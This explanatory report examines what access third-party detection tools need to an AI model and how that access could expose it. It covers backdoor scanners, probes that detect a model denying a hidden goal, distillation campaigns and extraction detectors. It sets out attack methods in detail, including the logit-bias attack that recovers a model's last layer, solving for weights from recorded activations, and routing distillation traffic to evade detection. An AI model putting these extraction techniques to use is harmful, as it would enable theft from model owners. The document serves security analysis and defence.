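# Security risks to model owners when third-party tools load or inspect their AI models

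## What does a detection tool need from a model, and who could misuse that access?

Companies that sell access to AI models usually keep the models on their own servers. Customers send in text and get text back, but they don't see the weights, the trained numbers that produce the output. A bank may still want to know whether a model carries a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger in the input sets off. A government institute may want to know whether the model could help someone build a weapon, and a rival developer may suspect that the model is a copy of its own. Each could use a detection tool, which is a program, made by someone other than the model's owner, that examines a model for some property. The model owner is the company or body that holds the rights to the model and controls its weights. The tool maker is the person or organisation that writes or operates the tool.

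Every detection tool needs the owner to grant some access to the model, ranging from permission to send a few queries to the complete set of model files. Someone else may be able to steal or leak whatever the owner provides, or use it to attack the model.

### One prompt through a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives the example of "Quartz ledger:", which becomes four tokens (Qu, artz, ledger and the colon). The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Every layer multiplies the lists by large matrices, and a step called attention lets each token's list use information from earlier tokens. Training sets the numbers in these matrices, called weights, which then stay the same for every prompt. Anyone who has the weights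 and the architecture (the plan of which matrix goes where) can run, alter or copy the model.

Activations are the lists of numbers that the layers output. Unlike the weights, they change with every prompt, and they disappear unless somebody saves them. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final list into logits, which are scores for each token in the vocabulary that could come next. A small model has about fifty thousand of them. The software converts the logits z into probabilities with the formula pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again. Some interfaces also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of these probabilities.

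All of that happens in a forward pass, but computing gradients also requires a backward pass. Gradients measure how much a chosen quantity, such as the probability that the model refuses a request, would change if any one weight or number in the input changed slightly. Developers use gradients to train models, and attackers can use them to search for inputs that break a safeguard.

Loading a model means reading its files from disk, building the weight matrices in memory and starting the code that computes with them. Someone who only sends the model questions over the internet does not load it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a model as weights plus code and warns that an attacker can hide malware in the files, which then runs on the host when the model is loaded. Loading is therefore a risk to both sides, since the party that loads the model holds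 its weights and may also end up running code planted by the party that made the files.

### What the different tools read

A file scanner checks a model's stored files for malicious code, much as antivirus software does, without needing to run the model. Microsoft offers one for prominent models in its Foundry catalogue. File scanners don't assess how a model behaves, but the files they open usually contain its weights.

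Backdoor scanners look for behaviour trained into the model. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the best documented recent one, which relies on models' tendency to memorise the poisoned examples that taught them the backdoor. The scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally precedes a user's message, generates text under 510 sampling settings, and collects the fragments that keep recurring. It then puts each fragment in front of ordinary prompts and measures whether the model's attention from the rest of the prompt to the fragment disappears, whether the output becomes less random, and whether it departs from what the model would otherwise have written. Finally, it checks whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behaviour. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produces a fixed phrase and raised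 no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models with a harder backdoor that makes them write insecure code.

Microsoft states that this scanner needs the model files and cannot work on a model behind an API, the programming interface through which customers send queries. That is true of ordinary APIs, but the scanner needs only attention values, next-token probabilities and the ability to start the model from a bare marker. It uses forward passes and no gradients. An owner could run all four steps in-house and release only the final result.

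The first step may also fail on some kinds of backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea on a backdoor triggered by a style of writing, an obsessive tone about a fictional franchise, with no fixed phrase to memorise. Only one of 512 unprompted samples was related to the trigger. The test used plain sampling and short outputs, so it is stronger evidence against the premise than against the whole scanner.

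Khilar's method never runs the suspect model. It subtracts the weights of a trusted base model from those of the suspect, which leaves exactly what the later training changed. It then scores every token in the vocabulary by how strongly that change acts on it, and compares each score with the same measurement on about five clean models trained from the same base. For the backdoor with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top token out of 49,152 was "ledger". The method found a true trigger token in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models. It found none when the attacker knew the statistic and trained the model to suppress it, and that evasion had no downside for the attacker. There is also no evidence that the method works on models much above a billion parameters. A tool maker might still like this design because it avoids executing an untrusted model. For an owner, though, it is about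 the most demanding design, because the tool needs to read the weights of the suspect, the base model and the clean models.

In its simplest form, a probe is a weighted sum of a model's activations at one layer, fitted so that the total is high when, for instance, the model has just stated something false. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) built larger probes that take activations from six layers, spread between 30 and 90 percent of the model's depth. They also append a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", fill in the model's reply themselves, once as yes and once as no, and compare the probe's scores for the two replies. A tool that uses this method therefore needs to control the model's input as well as read its activations.

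On a set of sabotage tasks, the best probe, which reads the model's internals, reached an AUROC of 98.7 percent, only slightly above the 97.7 percent for the strongest monitor that read only the visible actions. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad action scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. A better argument for access to internals is a case that text alone cannot settle. Hollinsworth and colleagues took two models that both deny having the same hidden goal, one falsely and one truthfully, in transcripts with the same structure, and the probe told them apart with a score of 99.5 percent. Earlier work was less encouraging, and they cite a study in which probes failed on hidden goals. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that Google has nonetheless put probes into production versions of its Gemini models.

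Benchmark harnesses need the least access. A harness sends a fixed list of questions or tasks and marks the answers, so it only has to send text to the model and receive text back. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that log-probabilities make the marking more exact. Suppose a model gives the right letter on a multiple-choice question with probability 0.3. Sampling 100 answers estimates this probability with a standard error of nearly five percentage points, while reading the log-probability gives the figure after a single pass.

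The last kind of tool checks whether one model derives from another. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes watermarks, which an owner plants in advance, from fingerprints, which are already in the model and which a tester looks for afterwards. Testers can take fingerprints from the weights and activations or from the model's answers. In a comparison on 48 derived models, *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that three methods with access to internals identified the right base model every time, while two that saw only answers scored 52.1 and 58.3 percent. These scores overstate the gap, because the paper tested the first group on naming the base model and the second on drawing out a secret answer. But *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) also finds answer-based tests less reliable, because outputs vary from run to run while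 weights stay the same.

Newer copy tests try to manage with less:

- *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) takes up the middle case, where an API reveals per-token probabilities.
- *TokenPrint* (2026) puts 250 fixed questions to each model and measures how far the sets of most likely tokens overlap, which shows that models are related without establishing exact parentage.
- *Stemma* (2026) uses answers alone and reports more consistent results than earlier tests of that sort.
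- *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) includes a setting in which the tester has only some text and cannot query the suspect model.

Limiting a detection tool's access to a model matters more when the tool tests for copying than when it tests for other things, because the party that wants the test is often a competitor of the model's owner.

### Where the tool runs

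If the tool runs on the tool maker's machines and needs the model files, the owner has to send them. The owner then depends on the tool maker's honesty and security, with a contract as the main safeguard against unauthorized copying. A benchmark harness can also run on the tool maker's machines while the model stays on the owner's, with only questions and answers sent between them.

If the tool runs on the owner's machines, the weights stay there, but a third party's code runs next to the owner's most valuable files. The owner then has to worry about what that code does and what information leaves in its results. Google's probes avoid this problem because Google owns both the probes and the model. An owner can also bring in auditors instead of code. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Frontier AI Auditing* showing some material to part of an audit team on the company's premises,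 under a strict nondisclosure agreement.

An enclave, a hardware-protected area whose contents the machine's operator cannot read, is meant to remove the need for either side to trust the other with its secrets. The last place a scan can run is a user's own device, where the user scans a model that they downloaded or that came with an app. The model's owner cannot control which tool the user picks. If the weights are openly released, there is little left to steal, but a malicious scanner could still tamper with the model or attack the device.

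### Three levels of access

People in the field sort access to a model into black-box, grey-box and white-box. Black-box access shows only the model's outputs. Grey-box access shows some internal values or allows fine-tuning, which means training the model further. White-box access shows everything, including the weights. Charnock and colleagues turned these levels into three packages with the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in mind. Each package combines access to the model with information about it and time to work.

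AL1 is black-box access with minimal information. Besides ordinary queries, the evaluator gets earlier checkpoints of the model, its raw reasoning text, the ability to switch off the safety filters, and "helpful-only" variants, which were never trained to refuse requests. The evaluator also learns the system prompt and has at least 20 business days to test the model. In practice, outsiders have had less time; Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had under a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

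AL2 adds log-probabilities, control over how the model picks tokens, the safety filters' responses, fine-tuning on data of the evaluator's choice, and more detail on how the company ran its own tests. AL3 adds full access to activations, gradients and logits, fine-tuning towards any objective the evaluator specifies, direct access to the filters, and comprehensive documentation. The authors think the leading companies could provide AL2 now, and that ordinary safeguards would leave little security risk. They write that, as of January 2026, no external evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model.

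The access levels only loosely match what the tools need. A harness can work with AL1. Probes don't clearly fit a level, because the paper counts some activations as grey-box access but lists none in the AL2 package. The AL3 list doesn't mention giving the evaluator the weight files, and the paper suggests that white-box tests could run through an interface while the parameters stay on the developer's servers. Other writers use AL3 to include the weights themselves, a difference that matters a great deal to an owner worried about theft.

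### Who could do the damage

A dishonest tool maker could ask for access to examine the model, then use that access for something else. Charnock and colleagues give the example of an evaluator who uses the helpful-only version to get help with a cyberattack. They think it is possible but unlikely that outsiders would leak information, whether deliberately or carelessly.

An honest tool maker can also be hacked. An intruder who takes over an evaluator's account gets whatever access the model owner granted it. Even if the intruder gets no live account, the evaluator's disks may hold working methods for bypassing the model's safeguards, because the evaluator's job was to find them.

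The third source of harm is disclosure that the tool maker doesn't intend. A tool that works as designed can still produce output that reveals too much. Log-probabilities are the standard example. With enough of them, a reader can work out the width of a model's internal layers, which owners often keep secret. An evaluator who serves several companies may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to the next.

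Vetting the tool maker's staff may keep out dishonest people, but it does little against a stolen password and nothing to stop a report from leaking information about the model through overly precise numbers, so these risks need different remedies.

### The RUSI access–risk matrix

The most systematic attempt to match access with risk is *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. It reports the work of a taskforce that held three online workshops between October and December 2025. The workshops and individual consultations involved 39 experts in total, including evaluators, security specialists and people from the leading AI companies. The report covers only closed models and excludes access by regulators and police.

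The paper distinguishes seven categories of risk. Model theft means getting a working copy, either by taking the weights or by distillation (training another model on the original's answers). Capability reconstruction means learning enough about how the owner built the model to build something similar. Model manipulation means changing the model itself, for example by planting a backdoor, while a jailbreak or safety bypass gets round the safeguards without changing the model. Accidental exposure covers leaks through error or poor procedure. The remaining two, credential compromise and access persistence (access that continues after its authorised period), can make any of the others worse. The paper treats weaponisation, the use of the model for real-world harm, as an outcome rather than a category of risk.

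The matrix has a rating for each type of access against each risk. The ratings below are for the types that matter most to detection tools, and a dash means the authors saw no application.

| Risk | Querying the model | Reading its internals | Changing its internals | Access to its servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | medium | high | medium | medium |
| Capability reconstruction | low | medium | – | low |
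| Model manipulation | – | – | high | medium |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | high | medium | high | low |
| Accidental exposure | low | high | medium | medium |
| Credential compromise | medium | medium | medium | high |
| Access persistence | medium | – | high | high |
| Weaponisation (outcome) | medium | medium | high | medium |

Hurel and colleagues consider write access to a model's internals the most dangerous type, because it lets an adversary alter the model's behaviour directly. They rate queries and access to evaluation results as the least risky overall, but they find some risk in every type of access and a high risk of jailbreaks from plain queries. This is fairly encouraging for detection tools, because none of those described above needs to change the weights of the model it examines, although some capability tests involve fine-tuning a copy.

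The ratings are expert judgements, which the report calls "merely indicative rather than conclusive". A "high" rating means that the access is a main route to the attack and that the attack would be much harder without it. It doesn't measure how often anyone attempts the attack. The report also acknowledges that some of the threats are hypothetical, and most of its real-world examples come from outside third-party evaluation. Google, which supported the project, has a stake in the findings because it owns closed models of the kind at issue. However, evaluators also took part in the workshops, and the report argues against blanket restrictions.

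The matrix's coarse rows are a bigger problem for anyone choosing between tools. The matrix has only one row for reading internals, so a probe that takes activations from six layers gets the same "high" rating for model theft as a program that downloads every weight.

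## Can a model be copied through its answers?

People who can only send a model questions can still copy some of it in two ways. The first, distillation, trains another model on the answers. The new model imitates the original's behaviour, with gaps, and its weights need not resemble the original's. The second treats the outputs as equations and solves them for the weights. The results are nearly exact, but this method recovers little of a large model. The best-known attack on commercial language models, described in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024), recovered only the last layer. Stealing the weight files or reading activations takes more access than either method.

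*A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li et al., 2025) describes distillation as a minimisation problem. The attacker sends prompts x₁ to x_N to the target model M, records the answers M(xᵢ), and looks for a model M′ that minimises the sum of L(M′(xᵢ), M(xᵢ)), where L measures how far apart two answers are. The formula doesn't use M's weights or architecture, so the method works even when both are secret. In practice, the attacker usually fine-tunes an existing smaller model on the collected answers.

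### Solving for the weights

The academic work goes back to 2016, when Tramèr and colleagues showed that repeated queries to a prediction service could yield a substitute for the model behind it. The simplest case, logistic regression, needs only school algebra. The model multiplies each of its d inputs by a weight, adds a constant b and converts the total into a probability p. Since log(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d·x_d + b, each query that returns p gives one linear equation in d + 1 unknowns, and d + 1 suitable queries are enough to solve for all the weights and b.

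Other researchers then targeted small neural networks. As Carlini and colleagues recount, a 2019 attack rebuilt a two-layer network almost bit for bit from its gradients, and later attacks did without gradients by changing the input slightly and measuring how much the output changed. This method fails on a language model because its input is a series of tokens, which can't be changed by small amounts. Production models are also far larger and contain parts, such as attention, that these attacks can't handle.

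Carlini and colleagues started from the other end of the model, with its last layer. This layer is a matrix W that turns h, the final list of d numbers, into a list z of V logits: z = Wh. V is the vocabulary size, and d, the model's width or hidden dimension, is much smaller. In the 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama, d is 8,192 and V is 32,000.

If d were 2, every logit vector would be a mixture of the same two columns of W, so all of them would lie on one plane, even if each had thousands of entries. In a real model, they lie in a space of d dimensions. To find d, the attacker sends n random prompts and stacks the resulting logit vectors side by side in a matrix Z = WH, where H holds the n final lists. The rank of Z, the number of independent directions among its columns, can't exceed d. It rises by one with each new prompt until it reaches d, the model's width, and then stays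 there.

Rounding errors add noise, so the columns are never exact mixtures of each other. The researchers therefore computed the singular values of Z, which measure how far the data stretch in each independent direction, and looked for the sharpest drop. On the open model Pythia 1.4B, which has a width of 2,048, they found it at 2,047. Their estimates were within one of the true width on five of six open models. The exception was GPT-2 Small, where they measured 757 instead of the nominal 768, which they traced to the model effectively using only 757 of its dimensions.

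The same calculation gives the last layer's matrix W, but only in the form WG, where G is an invertible d-by-d matrix that the attacker doesn't know. Because Wh = (WG)(G⁻¹h), a model with last layer WG and input G⁻¹h to that layer would produce identical logits. Carlini and colleagues show that an attacker could in principle narrow G down, but could never determine W completely in a standard transformer.

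The researchers knew of no commercial API that returned whole logit vectors. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens, and it let customers add a number, called the logit bias, to any token's score. Together, these features let an attacker work out every token's logit relative to that of R, the token the model already favours. The attacker adds a large bias B to four unlikely tokens, which lifts them into the top five alongside R. Converting logits into log-probabilities subtracts the same constant from every score, so the constant cancels when the attacker subtracts one score from another: zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B, where z is a token's logit without the bias and y is the log-probability that the API returns. The attacker repeats this with four new tokens at a time until the whole vocabulary is covered.

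Four logits per query sounds slow. OpenAI's ada model has a width of 1,024, so the attacker needs about a thousand prompts times fifty thousand tokens, which comes to roughly 13 million queries. But the queries were extremely cheap:

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
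| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI approved the experiment, confirmed the widths and asked the team not to publish two of them. The team carried out the full extraction only on ada and babbage, then deleted the data. The paper's abstract gives $2,000 as the maximum cost for gpt-3.5-turbo, but that figure applies only to the cheaper of the two versions.

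The last layer is a small part of the model. In Llama 65B, it has 8,192 × 32,000 weights, about 262 million, or 0.4 percent of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for a stolen last layer and no obvious way to reach the layer beneath it. The width is more informative because it gives a rough idea of the model's total size.

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues had suggested removing the logit bias, replacing it with a list of banned tokens, adding noise, or refusing any request that combines a logit bias with log-probabilities. Hiding the log-probabilities alone isn't enough, because an attacker can raise the bias on a token until the model picks it, and the bias required reveals the logit. The best version of this method needed 3.7 queries per logit, about fifteen times as many as the attack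 that uses log-probabilities.

Later theoretical work includes *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024), which studies when an efficient algorithm can steal a model through queries. It covers a simplified class of models that includes the hidden Markov models of early language processing. For real systems, Zhao and colleagues judged in 2025 that complete recovery "remains impractical for billion-parameter models". Their survey mistakenly lists the Carlini attack among methods for copying a model's general abilities, but the last layer it recovers can't do anything without the rest of the model.

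The attack becomes much easier if an owner gives a detection tool complete logits. A forward pass produces a logit vector at every token of the prompt, so one 500-token prompt can give the tool 500 vectors. Nine such prompts would be enough to expose the width of a model with d = 4,096, along with its last layer up to the unknown G. Capping the number of queries is useless against this, but limiting how many vocabulary tokens the tool sees scores for works very well. For example, a multiple-choice harness needs log-probabilities only for the letters A, B, C and D, so its matrix has four rows and its rank can't exceed four even after a million questions.

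### The distillation campaigns

CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that companies have spent heavily on guarding their weights and that distillation bypasses all of this protection. The most valuable material for a distiller is the model's reasoning, the working it writes before its final answer, because this teaches the new model a method as well as a result. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes operators who manipulated their conversations with the model until it reproduced reasoning that OpenAI normally hides. They did this without breaking encryption or entering a database.

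Three weeks earlier, the US government had made its most detailed accusation so far in a joint Cybersecurity Advisory (2026) on distillation by Chinese companies. The National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens, over millions of exchanges, from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but object to its covert use on this scale in breach of the American companies' terms of service.

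According to the agencies, the six companies send their requests through ordinary APIs, cloud providers and aggregators that strip out information about the user. They also use "transfer stations", grey-market proxies that resell access and hide where requests come from, and they buy premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share. When one route closes, their software switches to another. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) highlights a claim that MiniMax redirected its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

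The agencies want American companies to watch for suspicious accounts and prompts, share what they find with each other and cloud providers, and "subtly alter responses" to anyone they suspect of distilling their models.

The Chinese side has disputed the accusations (三村, 2026, *米政府、中国AI企業6社の「産業規模の蒸留」を名指し DeepSeek・Moonshot・Alibabaなど*). The advisory itself also gives reasons for caution. The agencies write that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, but SecureWorld observes that this is an inference and that they present no direct evidence of state direction. The agencies also list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train V3 and R1. R1 came out in early 2025, whereas GPT-5 appeared that August and Sonnet 4.5 in September, so data from those two can only have gone into later versions. The models they list for Moonshot include gpt-oss-20b,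 whose weights OpenAI gives away.

It is harder to say how much of the Chinese companies' progress comes from distillation. The agencies call it the "critical core" of the companies' development, which they infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But scale is weak evidence of how much the distilled data helped. DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to its technical report, so even ten billion distilled tokens would be less than 0.1% of that. Yet a page of worked reasoning late in training can improve a model far more than a page of web text. Measuring the contribution properly would require training the same model with and without the distilled data, which only the companies can do.

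### How a detection run compares

Suppose a bank's detection tool sends a model 10,000 prompts, and each prompt and its answer total 500 tokens. The run would use 5 million tokens. It would take 200 such runs to reach one billion tokens, and the agencies allege several billion. The gap is wider when measured in exchanges. According to Lawfare, Anthropic attributed 16 million exchanges with Claude to Chinese labs, which is 1,600 times the bank's 10,000.

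This might not reassure a model owner. Lawfare also reports that Google counted a case of 100,000 queries to Gemini as an attack, and that number is only ten times the bank's total. Copying one narrow skill takes even fewer queries. In *Let Them Steal*, Dai and Dong (2026) simulated attackers who wanted GPT-4.1's answers on medicine, finance and law, and gave them between 100 and 2,000 queries.

If the tool has to estimate probabilities by sampling each answer 100 times, the bank's 5 million tokens become 500 million. An owner who withholds all log-probabilities to protect the last layer may therefore release a hundred times as much text, which is worse than releasing the four log-probabilities per question that the tool needs.

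The risk also depends on what the answers contain. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to see raw reasoning even at the lowest of their three access levels, and raw reasoning is what distillers work hardest to get. A dishonest tool maker with that access, or a thief using an evaluator's account, could get valuable material from far fewer than a billion tokens. Yes-or-no answers to questions about the model's honesty would be of very little use to them.

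### Detecting extraction in the traffic

A single distillation query usually looks like any other question, so detectors examine queries in bulk. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) collect 1,500 queries at a time and use a small language model to convert each into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. They then compare the new batch with a batch of past traffic that they believe to be harmless, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy. This is the average similarity between pairs of queries within the new batch, plus the average within the past batch, minus twice the average similarity between the two batches. The result is close to zero if both batches come from the same sort of traffic. The detector raises an alarm when the result exceeds the level that 95 percent of comparisons between two harmless batches stay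 below.

Liu and colleagues tested this detector on 14 pairings of attack queries with normal ones. It raised false alarms on 0.3 percent of harmless batches and caught every batch that consisted entirely of attack queries. When attack queries made up 10 percent of a batch, it caught 93.7 percent of the batches, and at 5 percent it caught 59 percent. Under the same conditions, six older methods raised false alarms on 7 to 17 percent of harmless batches. PRADA, a well-known detector from 2019, also missed more than a fifth of the batches made up entirely of attack queries.

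The weak result at 5 percent matters because real distillers dilute their traffic. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes a proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Honest evaluators, by contrast, typically send thousands of similar questions from one account, which is the easiest pattern to catch.

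The detector measures how unusual the traffic is, and a detection tool's traffic is very unusual. The 0.3 percent figure describes harmless batches drawn from the same sources that set the threshold, so it doesn't predict how the detector would treat an evaluator's traffic. In the test data, questions from SQuAD, a public reading-comprehension test, served as normal traffic, while one of the attacks used prompts in the style of SQuAD. Benchmark harnesses routinely send questions of this kind, so their traffic could resemble either one.

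Companies' own figures need the same care. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates from early evidence that new safeguards cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) gives the same range in another form, with distillers extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before. The classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1 percent of requests, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026), although a customer whose legitimate request is blocked may still have to pay for it. At that average rate, the classifiers would wrongly flag at most ten of the bank's 10,000 prompts. They would probably flag more if the prompts came from a tool that tests for deception, because such a tool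 may ask the model to explain its reasoning, as distillers do.

A similar problem arises when evaluators use one model to grade another's answers, as they often do. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, lists a version of this as an extraction technique, in which the attacker asks a strong model to grade answers and explain in full how it judged them. An evaluator who wants to check the grader's work would ask for the same thing.

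### When the owner alters the answers

Secretly altered answers are worse for testing than blocked requests, because the evaluator at least knows when a request is blocked. The agencies' suggested changes include shallower reasoning, a different but correct line of reasoning, and a different style. They advise against telling the account holder, who could respond by switching to another account. Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, reports that the agencies mean this only for "high-confidence" malicious requests. According to SecureWorld, the agencies also want companies to tell safety researchers and third-party evaluators about such changes.

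That exemption only works if the owner knows who the evaluators are. A bank that tests a model through an ordinary customer account gets no warning, and neither does a developer who quietly checks whether a rival's model is a copy of its own. If the owner mistakes either for a distiller, the results could contain errors that are hard to notice. Shallower reasoning would make a model look less capable of dangerous work than it is, and changes of style could disrupt a copy test that relies on the wording of answers.

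The defence that Dai and Dong propose shows how easily the mistake could happen. They give each query a suspicion score that starts at 0.20. The score rises by 0.15 if the query has eight tokens or more, by up to 0.15 for words such as "define", "explain" or "which", and by up to 0.35 as the session continues. Once it exceeds 0.6, the system adds a sentence mentioning an obscure, useless topic to each answer, in the hope that the attacker's software will spend its remaining queries on that topic. With a session budget of 1,000 queries, someone who sends ordinary "which" questions passes the threshold at about the 143rd query. Avoiding the listed words only delays this to about the 358th.

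Dai and Dong report no loss of accuracy for legitimate users, but accuracy is the wrong measure for a detection tool. The lure comes after a correct answer. To a tool that looks for backdoors, the model would look more or less like a backdoored one, because it behaves normally until the input fits a certain pattern and then starts bringing up the history of humoral medicine. The benefit to the owner is also modest, since the lures reduced the copy's agreement with the original by 6.2 percent on average.

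A model picks its tokens partly at random. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) proposes deriving the random numbers from the meaning of the query and from how often the account has asked something similar. Any one account still gets answers that are independent of each other and follow the model's normal distribution. But different accounts that ask similar questions get answers generated from the same random numbers, so a distiller with many accounts collects a lot of near-duplicates.

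In the simplest version, where all accounts get identical outputs, K accounts with T queries each are no more useful than a single account. The bound on the copied model's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T instead of 1/√(KT), so with 50 accounts it is about seven times larger than it would otherwise be. Diao and colleagues also found that student models trained on the coupled answers did worse at mathematics and programming.

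For an evaluator with one account, this is the least harmful of these defences. It could still mislead two institutes that test the same model separately and compare notes. Their samples would share random numbers without either institute knowing, so close agreement between their results would be weaker confirmation than it seemed. Whether this would happen on a commercial service is largely untested. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 studies of AI services, found that defences are tested on production systems less than half as often as attacks are.

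## What can leave through a tool's readings of the model's internals?

A detection tool that reads activations or gradients could expose a model even if the weight files never leave the owner's systems. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) favor giving auditors more access, but they still warn in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that withholding the weights is "neither necessary nor sufficient" to stop someone from rebuilding a model. A small subset of the weights is unlikely to help a thief much, and the weights can also be worked out from other numbers, such as the product of a layer's weights and the activations that enter it.

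### Solving for a layer's weights

A weight matrix W with d rows and d columns turns an input vector x into an output vector y = Wx. If a tool records d inputs and the matching outputs as the columns of two matrices, X and Y, then Y = WX. If no input is a weighted sum of the others, X has an inverse, and the tool maker can compute W = YX⁻¹. For example, with d = 2 and the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), the outputs are the two columns of W.

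A matrix with d = 4,096 has 16,777,216 weights. One long prompt can supply the 4,096 input vectors needed to recover them, since every token contributes one. At 16 bits per number, the inputs X and outputs Y take up about 34 MB each, and exporting both is enough to recover the whole matrix, apart from rounding errors. Someone who can work out the inputs independently needs only Y.

Reconstructing a complete model takes much more data. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama, some matrices take inputs of 11,008 numbers, so a thief would need readings from at least 11,008 tokens to recover them. A tool that logged every matrix's inputs and outputs for that many tokens would export about 46 GB, more than three times the size of the weights. Copying the weight files would be far more efficient, but the owner may have approved the 46 GB export as ordinary diagnostic data.

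Most tools don't record such pairs. A probe usually reads the output of a complete layer, which applies attention and several matrices, so no single W connects one reading to the next. Nonlinear functions between the matrices also discard information. ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero, so a zero shows only that the original number wasn't positive. A thief could still train a new layer to match the recorded inputs and outputs, but it would only approximate the original.

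Noise makes even the linear case harder. Exports at 16 bits keep roughly three significant digits, and inverting X magnifies the rounding error in directions where the inputs barely vary. If the inputs are a thousand times weaker in one direction than in the others, the error in that direction grows about a thousandfold. Taking more than d readings and fitting W to all of them reduces the error, so the attack is still possible with noise but needs more readings.

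Nonlinearity isn't a complete defence either. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) describes an attack on small ReLU networks that uses only their outputs. The attacker finds an input at which one neuron is about to switch on and compares the slope of the output on either side. The differences give that neuron's weights up to a common factor, which doesn't matter because the next layer can absorb it. After doing this for every neuron in a layer, the attacker strips the layer off and starts on the next. If a tool exported the activations from every layer, the attacker wouldn't need to strip layers off, because each layer's activations would already be separate.

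### Showing fewer than d directions

An owner can block the linear calculation by releasing too few readings. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents Talaria, a system that relies on this. Talaria processes a customer's prompt inside an enclave while the provider does the multiplications by W outside. This requires the provider to give the enclave the product R = MW, where M is a known matrix with m rows and m < d.

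Each row of M shows what W does in one direction. Because M has fewer than d rows, there is a nonzero vector z for which Mz = 0. Adding any multiple of z to any column of W leaves R unchanged, so infinitely many matrices fit what the customer can see. This leaves d(d − m) numbers free. With d = 4,096, that is 12.7 million of W's 16.8 million numbers when m = 1,000, and 4,096 when m = 4,095.

The limit applies to everything the owner releases about a matrix. Huang and colleagues bar the provider from issuing a second, independent R for the same W, because someone could stack the two and work out what one leaves hidden. They also require that the customer can't read the intermediate values inside the enclave, since enough input–output pairs would reveal W. A detection tool's limit therefore has to cover all its runs and all of the tool maker's accounts combined.

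The proof also assumes that the attacker knows nothing else about W. As Huang and colleagues acknowledge, this assumption can fail if the weights are mostly zero or if the owner stores them at low precision. A weight stored in 4 bits can take only 16 values, which rules out most of the infinitely many candidates for W. The attacker also may not need the exact matrix. If a model's activations lie mostly in a few hundred directions, knowing what W does in those directions may be enough to make a usable copy.

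The same kind of count shows that a simple, fixed probe reveals little about W. If v is the probe's list of coefficients, its score is v·y. Since y = Wx, the score depends on W only through vᵀW, which has d numbers. The tool maker can't learn more than those d numbers about W from the scores, however many prompts the tool runs. Six fixed probes on the same matrix would expose at most 24,576 numbers, or 0.15 percent of it. But a tool maker who can choose a new v for every run could recover all of W after 4,096 choices, so an owner should insist that the probe be fixed before the scan begins.

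### Rebuilding a model from gradients

The best-known early work on this problem concerned gradients. A saliency map marks the parts of an image that most affected a classifier's decision. In its simplest form, it is the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to its input. In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018), Milli, Schmidt and colleagues asked how many such maps a company could release before someone could use them to reconstruct its model.

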